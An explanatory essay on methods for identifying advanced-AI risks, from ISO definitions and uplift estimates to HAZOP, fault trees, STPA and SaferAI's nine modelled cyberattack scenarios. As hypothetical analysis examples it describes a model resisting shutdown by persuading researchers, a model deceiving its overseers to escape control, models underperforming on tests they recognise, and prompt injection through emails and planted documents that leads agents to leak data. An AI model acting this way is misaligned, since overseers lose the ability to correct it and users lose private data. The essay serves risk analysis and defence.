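# Identifying the Risks of Advanced AI: The Cyberattack and Bioterrorism Scenarios and What They Leave Out

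## What it means to identify a risk

Risk identification is the part of risk management in which people work out and record what could go wrong. Engineers have long done this for reactors and aircraft. For advanced AI, meaning the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, the practice is newer and few past accidents are on record, so much of the work is imagining chains of events that have not yet happened and describing them in enough detail for other people to check. Researchers have described cyberattack and bioterrorism scenarios in the most detail. Companies and governments use such descriptions when they decide whether to release a model and which safeguards it needs, so they will protect against a danger that nobody has described only by luck.

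The usual definition comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. ISO's *Risk management* (2021), the final draft of a vocabulary issued the next year, defines risk identification as the "process of finding, recognizing and describing risks". This includes identifying the sources of a risk, the events that may follow, their causes and their potential consequences. According to ISO, people can use historical data, theoretical analysis, expert opinion and stakeholders' needs. There is little historical data for AI, so people must rely more on theory and opinion, collected through structured techniques such as guided brainstorming.

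### The parts of a described risk

A risk source is an element that can create risk, alone or in combination with something else. The combination is often what matters. For example, a model that writes fluent Portuguese is harmless enough by itself, but it becomes a source of fraud when used by someone with a stolen list of a Lisbon bank's customers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) mentions more ordinary sources, such as poor data and unclear authority over decisions. It also describes how the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sorts the sources within a model into capabilities, propensities (tendencies in behaviour, such as making things up) and affordances (the tools, accounts and networks on which it can act).

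A hazard, more narrowly, is a source that can itself cause harm once something activates it. High voltage and pathogens are hazards. A muddled chain of command is not a hazard by this definition, though it may be why a pathogen escapes the laboratory. Writers on AI use the word more loosely and often call any dangerous capability of a model a hazard.

An event is an occurrence or a change in circumstances, such as an employee opening an infected attachment. ISO also counts something that was expected but didn't happen, such as a nightly backup that didn't run. An event can have several causes and consequences, and it can be a source of further risk, as the theft of a password is.

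The definitions of the remaining two terms come from ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the guideline better known as ISO 31000. A control is a measure that maintains or modifies risk, such as a model's refusal to answer a dangerous question, a supplier's screening of DNA orders, or a rule that large payments need a second signature. ISO warns that controls may not have the effect people assume. This warning is quite relevant to AI, where, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, many controls are recent and some have no sustained record of use in real conditions. A consequence is an outcome of an event that affects somebody's objectives. Consequences can cascade. For example, a hospital that loses its computers may postpone operations, and some patients may die who would otherwise have lived.

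Ziosi and colleagues divide risk management into five stages, of which identification is the second. In planning, an organisation decides what it will examine and how much risk it will accept. In identification, it lists the risks. It then estimates how likely and how severe each one is (analysis), compares those estimates with the limits set in planning (evaluation), and reduces the risks that exceed them (mitigation). Aviation has an unusually clear limit: failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites this limit as a model for AI. In practice the stages overlap, and many techniques serve two or three of them. But the later stages depend on identification, because an analyst cannot estimate the likelihood of a scenario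 that is missing from the list.

### Two definitions of risk and three questions

Specialists have struggled to define "risk." *The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) recounts that when the Society for Risk Analysis was new, it set up a committee to define the word. After four years, the committee gave up and suggested that each author choose a definition and explain it.

Two definitions of risk now dominate. ISO 31000 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", an effect that can be good or bad. The other definition comes from Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission produced for people who write safety standards. It defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm, where harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The probability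 depends on who is exposed to the hazard, whether a hazardous event takes place, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the damage.

For dangers to the public, the safety definition in Guide 51 is a better fit than the one in ISO 31000. ISO wrote its 2018 guideline for risks that organisations face, so the objectives in question are the organisation's own. If a developer's model helped somebody start an epidemic, the deaths would count under ISO 31000 through lawsuits and lost reputation, or because the developer had made public safety one of its objectives. Under Guide 51 they would count directly. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, prefer the safety definition for this reason, since the risks of advanced AI reach beyond the developer to society at large. Guide 51 also ties the level of tolerable risk to the current values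 of society, and it requests that designers consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning unintended uses that follow from readily predictable human behaviour. The guide's own examples of users are children, the elderly and people with disabilities, but it is also predictable that criminals will pick up a useful tool. The definition is less suited to damage to elections or civil rights, which is hard to express as injury, property damage or pollution.

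Under either definition somebody still has to say what the risk consists of, and for that most analysts go back to Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They reduced a risk analysis to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each answer is a triplet of a scenario s, its probability p and its damage x, and the risk R is the whole set of them:

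R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick objected to defining risk as probability multiplied by consequence. Kaplan later gave the example of a fire that has a probability of 0.01% and would cause $100,000 in damage. The product is $10, the same as for the certain loss of a ten-dollar note, but a sensible owner would prepare for the two differently. A triplet preserves this difference because it lists the scenario, its probability and its consequence separately.

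Kaplan and Garrick also responded to an objection that critics had raised against a well-known American study of reactor accidents. The critics argued that any list of scenarios is finite while the things that can go wrong are not, and that the worrying ones are those nobody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick agreed, and proposed adding scenario N+1 to the list to cover everything else, then asking what probability it deserves. Some evidence is always available, because nothing in that category has happened yet; if it had, it would be listed as its own scenario. This evidence is worth something for a reactor design with decades of operation behind it, but very little for a model released last month.

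### Why a capability is not yet a risk

Kaplan and Garrick used the ocean to illustrate the difference between hazard and risk. The ocean is a hazard for everyone, but crossing the same water is very risky in a rowboat and not on a liner.

Test results for AI models mostly measure what the models can do, which is only one part of a risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) puts leading models at about 52% and human experts at about 22% on the VCT, a test of practical virology knowledge from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. This is good evidence that the models can answer questions which trained virologists often get wrong. But it doesn't show who would ask such questions with bad intent, whether that person has a laboratory and the practical skill to work in it, which population is exposed, or how many people would fall ill. The score may also be a poor measure of ability, because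 a model that recognises a test may do worse on it than it could.

Murray and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, call capabilities "only the source of risk". They cite a formula from Wisakanto and colleagues that shows where a test score belongs:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given the misuse)

A benchmark provides evidence about only the first factor. Doubling the score doesn't imply any change in the other two, and if either of those is close to zero, so is the product. Touzet and colleagues similarly argue that a capability score is an input to a risk calculation and cannot be its result. Developers still tie most of their promised safeguards to capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra protection. They have a practical reason, since a company can measure a score before release but cannot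 measure what strangers intend to do with the model.

### Baseline and uplift

Criminals sent fraudulent emails long before language models existed, and terrorists have tried to make biological weapons without them, so the useful quantity is how much AI adds to these risks. The baseline is the starting level of risk, which Murray and colleagues set at attackers who make little or no use of AI, and the uplift is the increase over it. Researchers can measure part of the uplift in an uplift study, a controlled trial that compares a group with access to a model to a group without it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines a safety policy in which one developer promises to act at "material uplift" but never specifies how much uplift is material.

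The apparent uplift depends heavily on the baseline. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) divided 101 volunteers into four groups and sent each group a different kind of phishing email (a fraudulent message meant to trick people into clicking, paying or giving up a password). Of those who got an ordinary phishing message, 12% clicked on the link. The click rate was 54% for messages written by human experts, 54% for messages that an AI system researched and wrote by itself, and 56% for AI messages with some human correction. The fully automated messages therefore raised the click rate by 42 percentage points over ordinary phishing, but did not raise it over messages by human experts.

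The groups had only about 25 people each, so one person's click moves a rate by roughly four points. The volunteers had signed up to receive targeted marketing emails, which may have made them more likely to click, and the models tested were from 2024. More recent evidence points the same way: in the user study in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), readers found AI-written messages more realistic and less suspicious than known phishing emails. Even with equal click rates, a criminal could still gain by replacing the expert, who costs money and tires. Heiding and colleagues estimated that automation could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable when the audience is large. This is uplift in the number of attempts, with the success rate of each attempt unchanged.

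Some developers instead use their own previous model or a competitor's as the baseline for a new model. Each release may then add only a little risk, so no single comparison shows that the total keeps growing. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as a baseline could lead to exponential growth in overall risk. A baseline without AI avoids this problem, but it becomes harder to observe every year as fewer attackers work without AI.

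### One risk as a row in a register

Organisations commonly finish identification by entering the risks they found in a risk register, a table with one row for each risk. Ziosi and colleagues want the register to also record the assumptions and methods behind each entry, and any later changes, so that an outsider can trace how the entry came about. Here is a row for an AI-written phishing message that leads to a stolen payment.

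| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | A model's ability to write a fluent, personal business email, together with the attacker's access to that model |
| Actor | A criminal group that wants money and writes the victim's language badly |
| Events | The group chooses a company; the model drafts a message in a supplier's name with new bank details; a clerk believes it and pays; the group moves the money out of reach |
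| Controls | The model's refusal to write the message; the company's spam filter; a phone call to the supplier before any change of bank details; a freeze on the transfer |
| Consequences | Loss of the payment, perhaps $123,000; the cost of the investigation; a quarrel with the real supplier |
| Assumptions | The baseline is the same group without AI; one clerk can release the payment; AI changes the number of messages but not the sum lost in each theft |

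The figure in the consequences field comes from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which collects complaints about internet crime in the United States. Victims filed 24,768 complaints about business email compromise, the type of fraud in the table, and reported losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. Under the broader heading of phishing and spoofing, the average was about $1,100. If the same email led to a different kind of theft, the loss could be about a hundred times smaller, so an entry that reads only "phishing" doesn't show how large the harm would be. The FBI also marked 22,364 complaints of all types, with losses of $893 million, as related to AI. That sum should not be entered as uplift, because some of those frauds would have succeeded without AI, and victims cannot always tell whether AI wrote the messages they received.

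A row becomes a risk model when numbers are attached to its steps. A risk model is a scenario in stages, with a likelihood and a size of harm. (Many authors write "threat model" when the scenario involves a deliberate attacker.) Murray and colleagues build theirs from four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. For example, if ten groups each send 1,000 messages a year and one message in a thousand leads to a payment of $123,000, the baseline is ten thefts and $1.23 million a year. The figures for every factor except damage are invented. If AI lets each group send five times as many messages, equally convincing, the total rises to $6.15 million, and the uplift is $4.92 million. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this scheme to nine kinds of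 cyberattack and estimates the effect of AI on each factor separately.

The least certain input in the phishing example is the one-in-a-thousand chance of payment. Heiding and colleagues counted clicks. After a click, the clerk's judgement, the bank or a phone call to the supplier could still prevent payment, and their trial didn't measure how often any of these does.

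## How analysts search for risks

Analysts can list familiar risks such as phishing from memory, but they need a method to find the risks that nobody would think of. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed practices in finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories and found more than 100 techniques for assessing risk. (The companies in the title, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, aim to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at a wide variety of cognitive tasks.) Koessler and Schuett selected ten techniques, three of which are for identifying risks: scenario analysis, fishbone diagrams and risk classifications. They left out several of the best-known engineering methods, including HAZOP, FMEA and fault trees, which were developed for hardware and may be too simple for risks with many interacting causes.

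The methods differ mainly in where the analyst starts. Some analysts start with a source of risk and reason forward to possible harms, some start with a harm and reason backward to its causes, and some start with a diagram of the system and go through it.

### Forward from a source

The simplest forward search is a workshop. In a hazard identification study (HAZID), people who know a system from different sides go over a description of it and write down every hazard they can think of. HAZID has no particular method for thinking of hazards. The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) adds prompts. A facilitator combines "what if" with guide words about matters such as timing and amount to form questions like "What if the reply goes out a day late?" Both workshops depend on the description participants are given. Participants studying a chemical plant can work from drawings of its pipes, but there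 is no complete list of uses for a general-purpose model, and users find new ones after release.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is stricter. Participants divide a process into elements, state what each element should do, and apply guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to find possible deviations. They record the causes and effects in a worksheet. Suppose a company gives an AI agent, a model that can act through software tools, access to its email. The agent should send one correct reply to each customer who writes. Three rows of the worksheet might look like this:

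| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Effect | Possible control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | The agent sends no reply | It mistakes a cancellation for spam | The contract renews and the customer pays for another year | A daily list of unanswered messages |
| More | The agent sends far too many replies | The customer also has an agent, which answers every reply | Thousands of messages by morning; the email provider blocks the company | A limit on messages per hour |
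| Less | The agent answers only part of the message | It reads the last email in a long thread and skips the rest | The customer learns the price of a cake but not that it contains peanuts | A person checks replies about health |

The three guide words led to three plausible failures that are easy to prevent, and a company might well have missed the one in which two agents write to each other all night. But an attacker could also hide an instruction in an incoming email, telling the agent to include confidential prices in its reply, which security researchers call prompt injection. The agent would still send one reply, on time and of normal length, so none of the three guide words leads to the problem. Longer sets of guide words include "other than", which covers the attack in principle because the agent does something other than what the company wanted. But it also covers everything else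 that could go wrong, so it doesn't help analysts decide where to look.

HAZOP has a deeper problem with general-purpose AI. Analysts using it look for deviations from an intended function, but the developer of a general model intends it to help with almost anything. The email agent has a clear intended function only because the company narrowed a general model to one job. If a fraudster asks a general model for a polite letter to a business's accounts department and it writes a good one, the model has done what its developer intended, so the analysts would find no deviation.

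An event tree follows a single event to its possible outcomes. The analyst starts with an event such as the attacker's email and splits the path at each control, with one branch for the control working and one for it failing. Suppose, using invented figures, that the spam filter misses one such email in ten, the agent obeys one in five of those, and the employee who approves outgoing replies overlooks one in four of the results. The attack then succeeds with a probability of 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.25, or 5 times in 1,000. This calculation is wrong if the filter and the agent run on the same model, because an email that fools one will probably fool the other. If the agent obeys every email that the filter misses, the attack succeeds 25 times in 1,000. Touzet and colleagues observe that published estimates of AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies.

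In scenario analysis, analysts begin with the world around the system. They choose a few driving forces, combine them in every consistent way, and ask what risks each combination would create. In a textbook example from the energy industry, the outlook for natural gas is good or bad, and the government intervenes or leaves the market alone, which makes four scenarios. For AI, Koessler and Schuett suggest forces such as regulation and the open release of models, as well as working through emergencies such as a leaked model. The developer ends up with a handful of scenarios for the coming months or years and can watch for signs that one of them is coming true.

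The technique offers no guidance on which forces to choose, and there is little evidence that the resulting scenarios occur. Koessler and Schuett do cite one encouraging long-term test of a related method, the Delphi study, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing the group's reasons. In a 30-year exercise about the mental health profession in the United States, participants correctly predicted whether 14 of 18 scenarios would occur. However, the organisers had supplied the scenarios, so the exercise didn't test whether participants could come up with them.

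### Backward from a harm

People who can name a harm but don't know how it would happen can draw a fishbone diagram. The harm is the head of the fish, and the bones are categories of causes, such as people, equipment, methods and management. Participants go along each bone asking "why?" until the answers stop being useful. In one aviation example, the harm is a failed aircraft tyre. The cause listed under equipment is mismatched tyres, and they were mismatched because somebody had replaced an old tyre with a newer version.

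Koessler and Schuett suggest that the head of a fishbone diagram, the problem whose causes analysts look for, could be an AI model avoiding shutdown during a test. Some causes would involve the model's capabilities. Others would involve the researchers, since the model might persuade one of them not to switch it off, or the test procedure, which may leave nobody watching during a shift change. An analyst who looked only at the model's test scores would be unlikely to consider the shift change.

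If participants forget a category, they miss the causes in it. The diagram also can't represent causes that feed back into each other. For example, two companies may each release models early because the other does.

A fault tree adds logic to the backward search by putting the unwanted event at the top and connecting it to its causes with AND and OR. For a company whose email agent also forwards invoices, the top event might be a payment to the wrong account. This happens if wrong bank details reach the accounts department AND nobody phones the supplier. Wrong details arrive if an attacker plants an instruction OR steals an employee's password OR the agent misreads a genuine invoice. The tree shows that phoning the supplier protects against all three. An analyst who has a probability for each of the lowest causes can also calculate the probability of the top event.

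The probabilities at the bottom of a fault tree are hard to get for AI. Engineers know how often transformers and circuit breakers fail, and can combine those rates to assess a power grid. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that analysts can't easily break a modern AI model into parts like these, and that the model may fail in ways missing from the tree. Fault trees therefore work better for the accounts, approvals and phone calls around a model than for the model itself.

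Koessler and Schuett rejected using fault trees on their own because they reduce causes to straight chains of yes-or-no events. They acknowledge that the fishbone diagrams they recommend have much the same weakness. Fishbone diagrams are quicker and give participants more freedom, which makes them a good first step but doesn't justify using them alone.

### Through the parts and the control loops

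Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) begins with a list of the system's parts. For each part, the analyst records how it could fail, why, and what would follow. In many versions, the analyst also rates severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the ratings to get a priority number. FMEA suits the email agent's connection to the mailbox, which can lose, duplicate or delay messages, but it does not suit the model. "Produces wrong output" is a correct entry for the model, but it covers everything from a misspelt name to a leaked contract.

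Accidents can also happen when no part fails. On 6 May 2010, a very large sell order on an American financial market set off further selling by high-frequency trading programs. In less than half an hour, shares lost almost $1 trillion in value and recovered. An engineer examining any one of the programs might have found nothing wrong with it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats this "flash crash" as a precedent for the harm that interacting AI systems could do.

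System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is better suited to such accidents, because the analyst looks at how the parts control one another. The analyst first identifies the losses to prevent and the system states that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who or what controls each process, through which commands, and with what feedback. For each command, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if the controller fails to give it, gives it in the wrong situation, gives it at the wrong time, or keeps it up for too long or too short a time. Finally, the analyst looks for reasons why any of these harmful cases might occur.

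In a standard example about aircraft brakes, the danger is that the crew doesn't brake by hand when the automatic brake fails. The automatic brake could fail because the wheel-speed signals briefly drop to zero in a skid, which gives its controllers false information about what the aircraft is doing.

Koessler and Schuett sketch the same analysis for the training of a powerful model. The loss is that the model escapes human control. The controllers are engineers, managers and automated monitors. Their commands include shutting the model down, and their feedback comes from tests during training. The engineers might fail to act because the model has deceived them. In another example, a researcher gradually becomes convinced that the model is conscious and secretly gives it internet access. STPA is valuable here because the analyst must ask whether the feedback is reliable, and a model, unlike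 an aircraft's wheel sensor, might deliberately mislead its controllers.

STPA takes time, and its scope can be too narrow. Analysts may include only the parts of a system over which their organisation has some control, so a criminal using another company's model may fall outside the analysis. In 2025, Mylius applied STPA to frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. Wisakanto and colleagues cite this work when they warn that developers arguing for a system's safety may define its context so narrowly that they leave out some risks. An STPA team can make the same mistake. STPA's inventors say it has uncovered more causes of accidents than other techniques, but according to one risk textbook, it may uncover different ones. Either view supports using it alongside a simpler method.

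### Searching by what an AI system knows and can do

Wisakanto and colleagues accept that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm, so they sample the possibilities. They put breadth before precision, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Their assessors go through about sixty "aspects" of an AI system and its surroundings. These cover capabilities (such as autonomy), domain knowledge (such as the life sciences), affordances (such as access to tools) and impact domains, which are the things AI could harm (such as people's bodies or a society's institutions). Assessors also add hazards of their own, using sources such as databases of past incidents.

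For each aspect, the assessor asks what harm would become possible if it rose to the highest plausible level while everything else stayed the same. Asking this about the email agent's access reveals a risk that was not in the HAZOP worksheet. Many websites send password-reset links by email, so an agent with full use of a mailbox can also get into other accounts.

The assessor also considers both competence and incompetence, because a system can do harm by succeeding at something dangerous or by failing at something useful. Some of the worst cases may combine the two, as when a system plans well but predicts side effects poorly. The assessor then considers combinations of aspects. Sixty aspects make about 1,800 pairs and more than 34,000 triples, so Wisakanto and colleagues advise starting from known or imagined threats when combining more than two.

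Each hazard becomes part of a risk pathway with six elements. Take a system that answers questions from a store of documents:

- **Source aspect:** the system can add outside documents to its own store.
- **Hazard close to the source:** an attacker slips in a document that contains hidden instructions.
- **Intermediate step:** the system processes the document and stores it with the rest.
- **Propagation:** the system retrieves the document while answering an ordinary question, and follows the instructions.
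- **Hazard close to the harm:** it sends private data to an outsider.
- **Terminal aspect:** people's privacy and security.

Assessors can build such a pathway forward with an event tree or backward with a fault tree, so these older engineering methods still apply here.

The fourth element uses what Wisakanto and colleagues call propagation operators, which are named ways for a risk to spread or grow between steps. They work much like HAZOP guide words, but are applied to a society instead of a set of pipes. One operator is accrual, in which a small chance builds up over time. For example, an accident with a 0.1% chance of happening each month has about an 11% chance of happening within ten years. Another is correlation. If many hospitals buy the same diagnostic model, they will make the same mistakes about the same patients, so a second opinion from another of these hospitals won't help.

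Experts who reviewed the framework liked how it breaks down complex scenarios. Their approval doesn't show whether it helps people find more hazards, and Wisakanto and colleagues leave the study of its coverage and consistency to future work. They also warn that assessors may anchor on the categories and examples provided and so overlook stranger risks.

Chin describes risks along seven dimensions, which amount to seven questions:

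- **Intent:** does somebody mean to cause harm?
- **Competency:** does the harm come from a capability or from a failure?
- **Entity:** do humans act, or an AI, or both together?
- **Polarity:** is there one agent, or do several interact?
- **Linearity:** do causes follow in a line, or do they feed back into each other?
- **Reach:** does the harm spill over to people outside the activity?
- **Order:** is the harm a direct effect or a knock-on effect?

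Chin answers these questions for six catastrophic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control over AI; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and conflict between states. Chin also traces a pathway for each risk from hazard through event to consequence. The environmental pathway begins with the heavy energy use of data centres, which no test of a model's capabilities would reveal.

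The dimensions are better for sorting risks than for describing them. Weapons and cyberattacks get the same answers on six of the seven, although they have little in common in practice. The answers also involve judgement. Chin, for example, calls the competency behind gradual loss of control "variable" in one place and "competent" in another. Some pathways lack detail. In the pathway for conflict between states, any event could be the trigger, so an analyst has nothing to estimate.

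Chin chose the six risks because people already discuss them, but the dimensions could also help analysts find new ones. The dimensions allow 192 combinations, though many surely match no real risk. None of the six risks is classified as "incompetent", which is a reason to look harder for catastrophes caused by systems that are bad at an important job.

### Putting numbers on imagined events

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) addresses catastrophes that nobody has imagined yet. People tend to expect only the kinds of disaster that have already happened, which the paper calls the Lucretius problem. It proposes that one group write detailed scenarios and that a second group, of insurance underwriters, estimate the probability and cost of each. Decision-makers would then summarise the results, and the process would repeat.

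American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. For a federal data request in 2024, they had to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive material over Atlanta. The scenario specifies the street corner, date, hour and wind direction, so an insurer can map the contaminated area, look up the buildings and workers it insures there, and add up the claims.

Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Each new scenario moves something out of the unimagined group, much as an analyst using Kaplan and Garrick's method would take it out of scenario N+1 and give it a line of its own. Their simplest loss model comes from insurance:

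X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

The total loss up to time t, X(t), is the sum of the losses Z from each of the N(t) catastrophes that have occurred by then. Catastrophes arrive at random at a constant average rate, and the size of each loss doesn't depend on the other losses or on the number of catastrophes. The expected total is the rate times the length of the period times the average loss. With invented figures of one catastrophe every 50 years on average and an average loss of $5 billion, the expected loss is $100 million a year, and the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is about 18%.

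The simplest version also assumes that losses follow an exponential distribution, under which only about one catastrophe in 22,000 would cause losses more than ten times the average. This assumption is risky for new kinds of disasters, and Carpenter and colleagues go on to a more general family of models called Lévy processes.

They prove that, under certain assumptions about the cost of writing and assessing scenarios, their process gives better estimates than relying on history alone. The proof doesn't establish that underwriters can assess AI scenarios. Underwriters can use maps, property values and medical costs to estimate the losses from the Atlanta bomb, but for a catastrophe involving AI they may have no comparable losses to draw on, and no way to tell an event expected once in 50 years from one expected once in 5,000.

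Carpenter and colleagues recommend that the underwriters work independently of the writers. This seems wise, because each added detail can only make a story less probable, yet readers often find the longer story more convincing. Carpenter and colleagues also expect the process to calm exaggerated fears, since an implausible catastrophe may look less likely once somebody has to explain how it would happen.

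### What a list of risks is worth

Many searches begin with an existing list of risks. The best-known list for AI is the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). When Slattery and colleagues released it in August 2024, it held 777 risks from 43 earlier classifications, and it has grown since. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) describes the repository's two ways of sorting risks. The first is by cause, which covers whether a human or an AI is responsible, whether the act is intentional, and when it happens. The second is by domain, with seven headings that range from misinformation to misuse by malicious actors.

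Irigoyen and colleagues compare the MIT list with other classifications, including one by Uuk and colleagues with 13 categories of systemic risk. Two of those categories, warfare and harms to non-humans, don't have their own headings in the MIT list. For this reason, Koessler and Schuett advise developers to keep at least two classifications of catastrophic risks.

A good classification also helps analysts see gaps. Researchers at Google DeepMind sorted published scenarios in which AI pursues the wrong goals into a grid by technical cause and path to catastrophe. Two of the six cells were empty, both for catastrophes in which several AI systems interact. Koessler and Schuett started with a general classification of global catastrophes that mentioned AI only in connection with weapons. They recombined its categories and arrived at a new risk, the collapse of food supplies that have come to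 depend entirely on AI.

The number of entries in the repository is poor evidence of coverage, although a list of many hundreds of risks can make people believe that somebody has thought of everything. The entries come from published classifications, so the same danger can be listed several times under different names, and dangers that nobody has written about are missing. The fact that every known risk fits under one of the seven headings is also poor evidence, because the headings are broad enough to take almost anything. Koessler and Schuett say that such lists are rarely complete and want developers to review theirs regularly, for example every three to six months.

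But the objection applies only to people who treat a list as proof that their search is complete. A team that refuses to use a list will probably miss more risks, and may be just as confident that it has found them all. Anchoring is a real problem, but a team can reduce it by writing down its own ideas before it opens the list.

A list entry such as "AI-enabled fraud" is also much less specific than a scenario such as the register's row about the clerk and the false supplier. Nobody can say how likely "fraud" is without first deciding who commits it, against whom and over what period.

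Comparing entries in a risk register can mislead, because the more finely people divide a risk, the less likely each part looks. If a register has one entry for cyberattacks with a probability of 10% and ten entries for kinds of discrimination at 3% each, cyberattacks will rank first merely because nobody has divided them.

Touzet and colleagues find that published scenarios tend to stay within one domain and usually don't cover the whole chain from hazard to harm. Turning a listed risk into a scenario means choosing one case from very many. The researchers who modelled nine kinds of cyberattack did this by combining an actor, a target and a vector (the method of attack).

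## Nine modelled cyberattack scenarios, from phishing to espionage

The nine attacks come from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which SaferAI published in December 2025 with specialists from several companies, universities and research institutes. For each attack, the researchers estimated the yearly damage if attackers had no useful help from AI, if they had full use of the best models of late 2025, and if they had a model that could reliably solve every task in two hacking tests.

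### From 560 combinations to nine

For actors, the researchers used a scale of "operational capacity" (OC) from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The scale rates operations, and the researchers applied it to the people behind them:

- OC1 is an amateur who spends several days and up to $1,000 on an attack.
- OC2 is one to three people with about $10,000.
- OC3 is a criminal group of about ten experienced people with about $1 million.
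- OC4 is a leading hacking organisation, usually one that works for a state.
- OC5 is the best unit of a leading state, working on a top priority.

The researchers took the targets from American and British government lists of critical sectors, such as finance, health care and energy. For vectors, they started with seven types of attack described by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. Murray and colleagues note in their companion paper on the method that five levels of actor, 16 sectors and seven types of attack give 560 possible combinations.

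The researchers used four filters to shorten the list. They favoured attacks that had been common in the past, removed unrealistic ones (amateurs rarely manage to attack a power grid), required that AI make a noticeable difference, and dropped near-duplicates. They also replaced some of the seven types with complete attacks. Phishing, for example, is only a first step, since a criminal who has stolen a password still has to do something with it. Nine scenarios remained:

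| Scenario | Actor | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Phishing | OC1 | Small and medium businesses, regional banks | Changes the bank details on a genuine invoice |
| 2. Data breach | OC2 | Clinics, law firms, schools and others with sensitive records | Gets in with stolen passwords, copies the records and threatens to publish them |
| 3. Access broker | OC2 | Small and medium businesses | Steals passwords through phishing and sells them to other criminals |
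| 4. Denial of service | OC3 | Banks, retailers, telecoms companies | Floods a service with traffic for hours or days, sometimes for ransom |
| 5. Ransomware, small company | OC3 | Companies with 75 to 250 employees | Steals and encrypts data, then demands about $100,000 |
| 6. Ransomware, large company | OC3 | Companies with revenue of $250 million to $1 billion | The same, for about $1 million |
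| 7. Small infrastructure | OC4 | A regional electricity company | Cuts off power to tens of thousands of customers |
| 8. Large infrastructure | OC4 | An electricity company serving several American states | Cuts off power to about a million customers |
| 9. Espionage | OC5 | A large aerospace and weapons company | Steals missile and aircraft designs, using malware that keeps rewriting itself |

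Scenarios 5 and 6 use the same kind of attacker against a smaller and a larger victim, as do scenarios 7 and 8. The researchers paired them to see whether AI lets attackers move up to bigger, better-defended targets. No scenario concerns transport or emergency services, although these made up one of the researchers' four target groups.

### The chain of steps in an attack

As in the earlier phishing example, the researchers multiply four factors:

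annual harm = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

The probability of success is the hardest factor to estimate directly, so the researchers broke it down using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how real attackers behave. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, sorts this behaviour into 14 tactics, which are an attacker's goals (such as getting into a network), and lists many techniques for achieving each one. For each scenario, the researchers went through the tactics and generally kept those where failure would ruin the whole attack. The probability of success is then a product:

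P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁)

Each term is the probability that one step succeeds, given that the previous one did. Only the previous step needs mentioning, because an attacker who completed it must have completed all the earlier ones.

The researchers chose a simpler chain of steps over a detailed attack tree for a typical company network, because a tree that described one network well would fit others badly and there is little data at that level of detail. Each step in the chain either succeeds or fails, so it can't represent an attacker who copies half of the files before someone notices.

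### Ransomware without AI

The published baseline for scenario 5 shows where the numbers come from. In this scenario, attackers copy a company's files, encrypt the originals, and demand money both to unlock them and to keep the copies secret, which is called double extortion. The attackers are affiliates, who give a larger criminal operation a share of the ransom in return for using its ransomware.

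Nobody knows how many such groups exist. The researchers started with a rough total of 700 affiliates and assumed that 200 are groups of about ten people. They assumed that 40% of these groups attack companies of this size (80 groups), that 40% of those use double extortion (32), and that 29% of those get in through a flaw in internet-facing software. That leaves about ten groups, with a plausible range of one to 40.

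Three methods gave different estimates of the number of attempts per group each year: 150 based on the work involved, 350 based on records of past attacks, and 400 based on the income needed to keep a group together. The model uses 200, which gives the most weight to the first estimate.

The figure of 350 attempted attacks a year is questionable. The researchers inferred from past records that each person carries out three or four successful attacks a year. For a group of ten with a 10% success rate, that means about 350 attempts. But much of this evidence counts attacks per affiliate, and elsewhere the same calculation treats an affiliate as a whole group. If the records also refer to groups, the estimate falls to about 35 attempts a year.

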